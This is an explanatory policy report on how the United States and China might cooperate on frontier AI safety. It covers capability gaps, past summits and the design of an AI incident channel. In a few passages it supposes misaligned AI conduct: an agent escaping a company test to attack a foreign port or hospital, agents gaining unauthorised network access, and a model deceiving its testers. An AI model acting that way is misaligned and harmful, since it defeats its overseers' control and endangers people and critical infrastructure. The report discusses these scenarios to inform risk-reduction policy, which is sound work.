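# How the United States and China could cooperate on frontier AI safety, and how feasible each option is

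## Why would two rivals cooperate on AI safety, and how can their options be compared?

The United States and China are rivals in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and together they produce most of the world's strongest AI systems. Cooperation on AI safety means any arrangement in which the two governments try to lower the chance that such a system causes a disaster, whichever country it comes from. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents built on them. An agent is a program in which a model acts by itself over many steps, for instance by writing and running code. The two governments have discussed AI safety since 2023, and in September 2026 they agreed on an official AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

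Both countries could lose control of an AI system, meaning that it acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Both also face misuse by people who answer to neither government, such as criminals who use a model to break into computer networks or terrorists who use one to make a biological weapon. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%, though answering questions well is still some way from building a weapon. A third danger is escalation between the two states. If an AI agent attacked a power grid, either on its own or in the hands of a criminal group, the victim could mistake the attack for a deliberate act by the other government and strike back.

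Experts in both countries have named such dangers in public. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements by scientists and officials. A Chinese standards committee told providers to be cautious with any model able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee that loss of control could emerge in as little as a few years. Because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their collection is evidence that the worry exists on both sides, but not of how common it is. They also found that Chinese rules on AI security cover politically forbidden content too, so the two governments may mean different things by "security" in any negotiation.

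### How close the two countries are

The case for cooperation depends partly on how far apart the two countries' models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In index data up to December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States. The best Chinese model trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

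For 2026, the nearest equivalent from Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter the models, while developers of closed models keep the parameters private. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models resembles the gap between the countries. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged by four months on average. This should not be read as a Chinese gain of three months, because Epoch AI counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had needed a higher score than the closed one, the lag would have been six months.

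The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading American companies do not always release their strongest models. A US government evaluation gives some idea of the first effect. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had examined. DeepSeek's figures showed the model about level with American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it performed like a model released eight months earlier. CAISI is not a disinterested party, but it committed to its set of tests in advance. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also suggests that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two.

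A general score can also hide a model's ability in the skill that most worries defenders. In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed models at cyber attacks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The tests covered no other dangerous skill, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in cyber skill that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made that April.

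The next strong Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, did not repeat it. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported results on 41 tasks that required exploiting a known software flaw. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. It did complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

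Small differences in AI models' scores can take months to make up. On Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag between American and Chinese models came to 8 points when the leading models scored near 159. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model's score was only 2.7% higher in March, as Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reported, but even a lead of that size could take China months to close.

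A lag measured in months also doesn't show how China keeps up. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, and Chinese developers save effort by following methods that American developers have already proved. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the current lag at six to seven months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow American work so closely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that the gap may widen to nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

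Estimates for 2026 put Chinese models about four to nine months behind American ones. With a gap that small, a danger that first appears in an American model will probably appear in a Chinese one within a year or so, and if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model. AISI notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run copies unmonitored, and that the developer cannot withdraw it. Neither government can therefore fully protect its population by regulating only its own companies.

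### Why rivals cooperate on strategic technology

States have cooperated with their rivals on dangerous technology before. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to explain why. Some risks cross borders, so no state can manage them alone. For example, the United States and China have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrencies. Other risks fall only if both sides act. Bucknall and colleagues cite the November 2024 agreement that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A state that handed such decisions to a machine would endanger its rival, however careful the rival was.

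Rivals also cooperate for the sake of stability. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed standard, and the observed state may inspect the aircraft before take-off or supply its own. The flights don't limit weapons, but they make states more predictable to one another, which reduces the chance that one side misreads the other and escalates. States also sometimes pool money and skill because a project costs more than any of them can afford alone, as the United States and Russia did with the International Space Station.

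Sharing costs is probably the weakest motive for cooperating on AI, since companies in both countries already finance their own models, and American export controls are meant to withhold computing power, the resource China most lacks. Risks that cross borders are a much stronger reason, because a published model can easily spread between countries. Stability matters most where one government might misread an accident.

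Bucknall and colleagues observe that the two governments have still done much less together than American and Chinese researchers, who collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. They also warn that joint work could speed up a rival's progress, expose a government's secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant a hidden weakness in shared software. How justified these fears are depends on what the two sides would do together.

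### Five forms of agreement

An incident channel requires the least of the two governments. It is an agreed line, with named offices and rules, for telling the other government about a serious AI incident. If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and began to disable the computers of a Chinese port, an official in Washington would use the channel to tell Beijing what the agent is, that nobody ordered the attack, and how to block it.

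In an information exchange, the parties keep telling each other about dangers they have found or safeguards that work, even when nothing has gone wrong. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons themselves.

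Joint testing is any arrangement in which both countries evaluate AI models by shared methods, from comparing results to examining the same model. For example, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, evaluated Kimi K3 and published one set of findings, although their governments are allies. Like a channel or an exchange of information, joint testing is what diplomats call a confidence-building measure, because it reduces misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what either may build.

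Governments begin to bind themselves when they declare red lines, meaning behaviours, uses or capabilities of AI that must not occur. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons set one. But a declaration alone gives neither side a way to check whether the other respects it.

The two governments could agree to verified limits, such as a ceiling on the compute that any developer may use to train a single model. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, and training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. Inspectors or monitoring devices in data centres would check that nobody exceeded the ceiling, in order to catch breakout, a secret or sudden advance by a party that is supposed to be observing the limit. American and Soviet scientists developed similar methods for nuclear weapons in the Joint Verification Experiment,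 and their work contributed to progress on arms control agreements.

This order is based on how much each form of cooperation restricts a government, and other measures would change it. For example, a declaration of red lines needs a text and two signatures, whereas joint testing needs staff, money and access to models for as long as it lasts. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties state shared views or pursue the same goal in parallel, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. A government may well find coordination on a serious matter easier than collaboration on a minor one.

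### Tractability, verifiability and impact

Whether a measure is worth pursuing depends on how much it requires, whether the two governments would agree to it, whether either could catch the other cheating, and how much good it would do.

| Yardstick | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractability: how likely it is that both governments would conclude a measure and staff it, given their present positions | Both have accepted the measure or something close to it, and have offices that could run it | Neither has ruled it out, but they have no text, or one of them would have to soften its position | At least one would have to abandon a declared policy |
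| Verifiability: how well each side could detect that the other was breaking the agreement | Each would soon notice a serious breach by means it already has | Each would notice some breaches, but late or only with the other's help | A party could break the agreement for years without the other noticing |
| Impact: how much catastrophic risk a measure would remove if it were kept | It would remove a large part of at least one shared danger | It would prevent or contain some disasters and leave their main causes in place | It would leave the dangers roughly as they are |

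Tractability can change quickly, for example after an election or a bad accident. Impact means the effect a measure would have if both sides kept the agreement. Doubts about cheating count only under verifiability, so that they are not counted twice. A measure with low verifiability can still work. The United States did not have to check whether the Soviet Union used permissive action links, because Moscow had its own reasons to prevent an unauthorised detonation.

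The yardsticks can be combined by multiplication. A measure's expected benefit is the chance that the governments agree to it, times the chance that they then comply with it, times the share of catastrophic risk it would remove if they did. All the numbers below are invented.

| Invented figures | Incident channel | Verified ceiling on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both governments conclude it | 80% | 5% |
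| Chance that they keep it, once concluded | 90% | 50% |
| Share of catastrophic risk removed if kept | 5% | 60% |
| Expected share of risk removed | 3.6% | 1.5% |

If kept, the ceiling would do twelve times as much good as the channel. The channel's expected benefit is still more than twice as large, because the governments are much more likely to agree to it and keep it. But this result is sensitive to the estimates. If the chance of agreeing to the ceiling were 12% instead of 5%, the two measures would have an equal expected benefit of 3.6%. If the channel removed only 2% of the risk, its expected benefit would fall to 1.44%, slightly below the ceiling's. Nobody knows these quantities to within a few percentage points, so the method is more useful for showing which assumption a ranking depends on than for producing the ranking.

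Multiplying this way also assumes that a broken agreement does no harm, which is roughly true for a channel. A broken ceiling could be worse than no ceiling, because the side that kept to it would have held back while the other advanced. If a breach added 20% to the risk, the expected benefit of the ceiling would drop from 1.5% to 1%.

Its largest omission is the effect that one agreement can have on the chance of another. Officials who have handled a real incident together may find it easier to negotiate about compute. If a working channel raised the chance of a ceiling from 5% to 10%, the ceiling's expected benefit would double to 3%. Part of the channel's value would then come from making the ceiling more likely, even though the table lists the two as competitors. But governments that can point to a channel may feel less pressure to attempt anything harder, and if the chance of a ceiling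 fell to 2%, its expected benefit would fall to 0.6%.

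## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the two governments agreed that humans should control any use of nuclear weapons. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel. The Trump administration says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. None of this limits what either country may build. Most of it came out of meetings between the two presidents.

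### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping held the first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious at Woodside about wanting an emergency line between the capitals. The leaders did not create one there, but they authorised diplomats to start talks the following year.

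Those talks opened in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. The Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls on advanced chips.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the paper two reasons. He said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also said they expected less than Americans did from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a model that can do any intellectual task a human can, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed.

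The disagreement matters for later attempts because a vivid enough demonstration of the danger could change Chinese officials' minds if they really found it abstract, but would change less if they understood it and were bargaining over chips. Sullivan and Remler both served in the American government, and the Chinese delegates may remember Geneva differently.

On 16 November 2024, six months after their diplomats had failed to reach an agreement in Geneva, Biden and Xi agreed that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They met in Lima at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China had never stated this position before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. Xi complained about export controls in Lima too, so that grievance was not enough to prevent an agreement.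 But the request in Lima was smaller. The Americans had wanted a broad discussion of runaway AI in Geneva, whereas in Lima the two presidents had to accept only one principle, which required neither to give up anything he was known to want.

That principle is narrower than some summaries suggest. The Los Angeles Times describes the Lima accord as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but command and control also includes the sensors and computers that detect an incoming attack and the software that lays out options for a commander. A country could use AI in all of these and still leave the decision to fire to a human. The principle, as NPR reported it, also doesn't define "controlled by humans", and a president who has four minutes to approve a strike that a model recommends is formally in control.

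Sullivan called Lima a "breaking of the seal" and says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. He says they favoured a far more hands-off approach and weren't particularly interested.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The Trump administration's interest grew in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos that April, a model much better at cyber attacks than its predecessors. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel in time for President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A senior administration official said the White House wanted to use the visit to "open up a conversation", and that the channel's form was "yet to be determined".

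On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI during the visit and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In that account, he gave no date or agenda for the talks and did not say who would lead them or through what channel they would take place.

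It is hard to establish how much of this was due to Mythos. The evidence is the timing and what American officials told reporters in the week of the summit. A role for Mythos would fit Sullivan's explanation of Geneva, because a model that can break into banks and government databases is more than an academic worry. Remler says that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". But despair at being so far behind differs from fear of an accident, and it could as easily push a government to catch up as to negotiate.

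The alarm was also not widely shared in Washington. The change had come from the White House. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said in the same week that formal talks with China on governing AI had almost no support among American policymakers.

### The trade talks and the September summit

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the trade negotiations with China, took up the idea. On 20 September he met his Chinese counterpart in those negotiations, Vice Premier He Lifeng, in New York. A report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战*, describes two ideas from their meeting, a system for notifying each other of AI incidents grave enough to concern national security and a standing dialogue. According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, Bessent proposed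 the notification system amid concern about cyber attacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. VietNamNet relied on the Russian state broadcaster RT for its account.

Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. The round also covered tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. In *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the ministry's spokesman revealed nothing about the content of the AI talks.

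By then Xi was in Washington on a state visit, from 23 to 25 September. Trump had written beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. At the White House, however, Xi said that both countries had "the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep its development under human control, as AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster pointed out that official statements on other areas of cooperation usually mentioned strengthening cooperation or dialogue, while Xi had added the duty to manage AI. The account linked this duty to misuse and loss of control, a subject that Chinese delegates had dismissed in Geneva two years earlier.

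The White House then published its list of results, the *Fact Sheet* (2026), late on 25 September, Washington time, and China published its own on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from the fact sheet and the corresponding passage from the State Council, China's cabinet.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
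| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Scope | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The passages match so closely that officials must have worked from a shared draft, and the obvious difference is what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he says makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing never confirmed this. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's Foreign Ministry as saying only that it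 "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording". The ministry itself kept using "artificial intelligence".

The difference in names has no practical effect for now, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. Elsewhere, though, the term usually means a system far more capable than any human, so a future official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent.

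The phrase "next exchange" implies an earlier one, presumably the AI session in New York, although *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, calls the November talks inaugural. The American wording, "by November", sets a deadline, while the Chinese wording, "in November", fixes the month. The Korea Times took both to refer to the presidents' meeting at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. If so, a conversation between Trump and Xi would satisfy the text even if specialists from the two sides never met.

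The two texts have the same gaps about the channel. Ben Berkowitz of the American news site Axios noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. VietNamNet added that the governments had not explained how it would work or which agencies would use it. The presidents had therefore agreed in September to create a channel, but it did not yet exist.

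Trump said on 26 September that AI had taken up relatively little of his time with Xi, and that they had spent most of that time on the new name. He also ruled out developing AI jointly, saying that the United States was far ahead and that whoever is ahead does not want to share. Two days later Guo described a broader role for the dialogue, calling it an "important pathway" for governing AI globally, but said that the United Nations should have the central role.

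### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue so far, to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also warned listeners to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

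Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, The Straits Times reported. This went further than the September texts, which refer to risks and benefits in general but not to testing. He had also suggested, in remarks Yeni Şafak reported in September, that the talks could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments. These topics would make a serious agenda, but so far they are one minister's expectations, and the Chinese statements on the dialogue describe its subject only in general terms.

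Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. China's official summary of the meeting, published by the state news agency Xinhua, includes a sentence on AI. Global Times' version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He had used nearly the same words at the White House in September, so the sentence looks more like a standing position than the result of a new negotiation.

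American accounts of the meeting were bolder, and they varied. Trump told NBC the same day that he and Xi both thought some limits on AI would be good, at least at a minimum. Asked what the minimum was, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reported for a Hong Kong news site in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, and that he announced "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference on 20 November.

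The most specific claim came from Bessent, in a television interview with CNBC on 20 November. In the transcript of The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gave three versions of what the presidents had agreed:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
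- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The three versions set different rules. The first forbids a drone from choosing and destroying a truck without human approval, because choosing a target is a military decision. The other two probably allow it, because destroying one truck is not a major operation. All three require only that humans be involved, which is weaker than what the presidents said in Lima in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An officer who switches on an automated system and then leaves the room has been involved in what it does, but few people would say that he controlled it.

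The Chinese readout supports human control in general but does not mention the military in connection with AI. Xi may have agreed in conversation to a military rule that Beijing then chose not to publish, or Bessent may have applied Xi's familiar line about human control to the military. Frudd writes that his newspaper, The Epoch Times, asked the White House for more detail about the agreement and had received no reply by publication.

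The guest list weakly supports the second explanation. The American officials included Bessent and the secretaries of state and commerce, and Xi brought He Lifeng and the Chinese foreign and finance ministers. 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a Taiwanese report, names about fifteen people, none of them a defence minister or a general. The list may be incomplete, and both presidents command their armed forces and can make a promise without anyone's permission. But working out a rule that soldiers have to follow would normally require someone from the armed forces.

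In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They had not decided which operations count as major or how much human participation would be enough. Beijing has not confirmed the understanding, so for now it is best treated as an American description of a conversation.

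It is also uncertain whether the dialogue itself met in November. Neither Frudd nor Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) mentions a separate session in reporting on Shenzhen, so the presidents' conversation may have been the promised exchange, as The Korea Times had expected. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Chinese readout also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unknown whether the plan will cover AI.

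### The form of these agreements

Almost every step so far came from a meeting between presidents. The Geneva talks failed, and they are the clearest case of officials meeting with no summit near. The New York talks of September 2026 succeeded within days of a state visit for which both governments needed results. With so few cases this could be chance, but the pattern makes sense. Presidents can accept wording that their ministries would argue over for months, and officials have to finish in time for a summit. However, progress then depends on how interested the two presidents are in the subject and how well they are getting on. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, which is unusually often.

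Reliance on presidents also explains why the texts are short. The White House covered both the dialogue and the channel in 44 words. The two sides can agree on such a short text quickly because it leaves out every question on which they might differ, such as whether a company's failed safety test counts as an incident. The officials who run the channel will have to settle those questions, and they won't have a summit every two months as a deadline.

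Trade negotiators have hosted the AI talks so far, which has advantages. By September they had held eight rounds of consultations, so they knew one another and had a routine, and Bessent and He Lifeng both have direct access to their presidents. The AI talks could therefore begin without a new institution. But a finance ministry is an odd place to send a warning about a runaway AI agent, which would first concern the people who defend computer networks. Disputes unrelated to safety could also disrupt the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls again, and China's Commerce Ministry, which had announced the first AI talks, threatened countermeasures. The AI talks might lose their host if the trade truce collapsed, and the truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen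 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

It is also unclear whether the channel is working yet. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two countries were establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. As of late November, the presidents were next expected to meet in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

A delay would not by itself mean that either government had lost interest. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi chartered a Board of Trade to manage trade in non-sensitive goods. It first met, by video, about six months later, on 13 November. If the incident channel takes as long, it will open around March 2027.

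## Would a channel for AI incidents work when it was needed?

For a warning to reach the other government, a company would first have to notice that one of its systems had done something dangerous and tell its own government. Officials there would decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on, and a named office would send a message that the other side could authenticate. The other side would reply, and both would keep exchanging information until the danger was over. The decision of September 2026 covers only the line between the governments. The earlier steps are weaker, because neither government can count on the company responsible to report an incident.

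### What companies must tell their own governments

No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, Lee and Hedlin write in their October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. In a voluntary White House accord signed in September, leading companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but not to notify a regulator or meet any reporting deadline. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, but it is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its proposals binding.

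Some states have gone further. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 requires reports within 72 hours. But these reports go to state officials, who would have to alert Washington before anyone could alert Beijing. And California's definition covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it might not cover an agent that broke into a foreign hospital and only copied its records.

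Washington therefore depends on companies to report incidents themselves. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) points out that some of this year's intrusions by AI agents became known only because the companies reported them. She also worries that a channel between governments would draw attention away from the developers whose failures caused the incident. That seems a good reason to have a reporting duty as well as a channel, since a company with no such duty has a strong incentive to delay reporting while its lawyers review the incident.

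China has more rules and fewer political obstacles to adding others. Lee and Hedlin write that its main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has recently demanded safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. General cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025 also require network operators to report serious incidents within hours. But those rules are aimed at operators whose own networks are damaged, so it is less clear that a Chinese laboratory would have to report its own agent for breaking into someone else's network. Kyle Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese rules on AI itself are generally aimed at political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders or chatbots that make users dependent.

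Beijing would also struggle to interpret a report. Several ministries and agencies share AI oversight, and China has no specialised body like CAISI, the American testing centre. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of Lee and Hedlin's commentary, adds that some agencies lack the technical skill, while many of the best experts work at private institutes with no power to inspect a company's internal logs. The American side is short of money. CAISI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI, even though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

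A government that wanted to fix this would have to make several choices. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven, including who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the person reporting can stay anonymous and what happens afterwards. For a cross-border warning, the most important is probably whether companies must report events that could have caused harm but did not. A warning would help most when an agent has entered a foreign power company's network but has not yet done anything.

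### Which incidents would count

Neither government has yet defined what counts as an incident. Before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts about threats to national security. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that these alerts could cover rogue AI detected anywhere in the world and any action by an autonomous system that the other side could mistake for an attack.

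The American broadcaster VOA asked three analysts what might set off a notice. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, expected one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separated accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Their answers lead to different results:

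| Event | Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent | Chan: serious harm | Sisson: accident or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent copies files from a foreign website and damages nothing | Notify | Don't notify | Accident |
| An agent shuts down a foreign hospital during a test | Notify | Notify | Accident |
| Criminals use a model to black out a foreign city | Unclear, because people directed it | Notify | Attack |
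| A model deceives its testers but never leaves the laboratory | Don't notify | Don't notify | Unexpected behaviour |

Triolo's trigger would give the earliest warning, but it could produce many notices about trivial intrusions, and officials who receive too many soon stop reading them. Chan's would produce few notices, but they would come late, because by the time a hospital has closed, its government is already looking for a culprit. Sisson's distinction matters a great deal for how the other side should respond, but in the first hours nobody may know which kind of incident it is. She adds that anything touching nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders, and officials could apply that rule without knowing the cause.

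A treaty on nuclear accidents suggests a way to combine these ideas. In April 1986, the Soviet Union did not disclose the explosion at Chernobyl until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both the United States and China later joined. It applies when an accident has released, or probably will release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety. An equivalent for AI would require one country to notify the other once an agent had entered systems there, or probably would, and could do serious damage, but would let it explain the cause later.

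The convention has not always produced a notice. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there. The stations could at least show that something had happened. An AI agent also leaves traces, but it can falsify them, and code doesn't reveal its country of origin as reliably as wind patterns revealed the ruthenium's.

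The channel could also miss incidents involving models that anyone can download. Bessent said in November that each country would notify the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. That works for a closed model, which runs on computers its developer controls or rents. But if criminals in a third country used a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 to attack American banks, the US government would find out first. Moonshot AI would have no way of knowing, so Beijing would have nothing to report.

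### Sending a message and getting an answer

The most frequently cited model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open one in each capital, and the American and Russian centres are set up to exchange messages about arms control agreements at any hour. Al-Sayed sees an advantage in their short, fixed formats, because each government has to settle technical and procedural questions in advance to design a form. A form is also easy to translate, and an official can leave a box blank where a diplomat might feel obliged to explain. But the nuclear centres mostly report their own governments' actions, while an AI centre would report what a private company had done, often before anyone understood it.

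Washington could have its end of the channel run by CAISI, the Super Intelligence Force or the State Department, which runs the nuclear centre. In China, the Cyberspace Administration has the broadest remit for AI, though the security services may know more about an intrusion. Triolo told VOA that the job would probably need dedicated technical staff, in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator. These staff would need to understand log files and be senior enough to contact a minister at any hour.

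The United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame this mismatch for the talks' failure. The same mismatch on an incident channel would do more harm than at a conference, because an American engineer would lose hours of response time trying to explain a malicious software package to a Chinese diplomat.

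The offices would also have to know that a message was genuine. A model that can break into a government network might be able to imitate an official's voice or send false messages from the official's account, so the two sides would have to exchange codes beforehand and test the line regularly. Cold War operators tested the hotline between Washington and Moscow every hour. With regular tests, a sudden silence on the line would also be a sign of trouble.

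### How earlier lines fared

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Ruhl (2024) recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to hand his telegrams to a messenger and hope that he went straight to the telegraph office. The leaders used the hotline during several crises, including the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty in error, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards it were going only to investigate. An AI incident channel would do much the same job of explaining alarming events that the other side can see but might misread.

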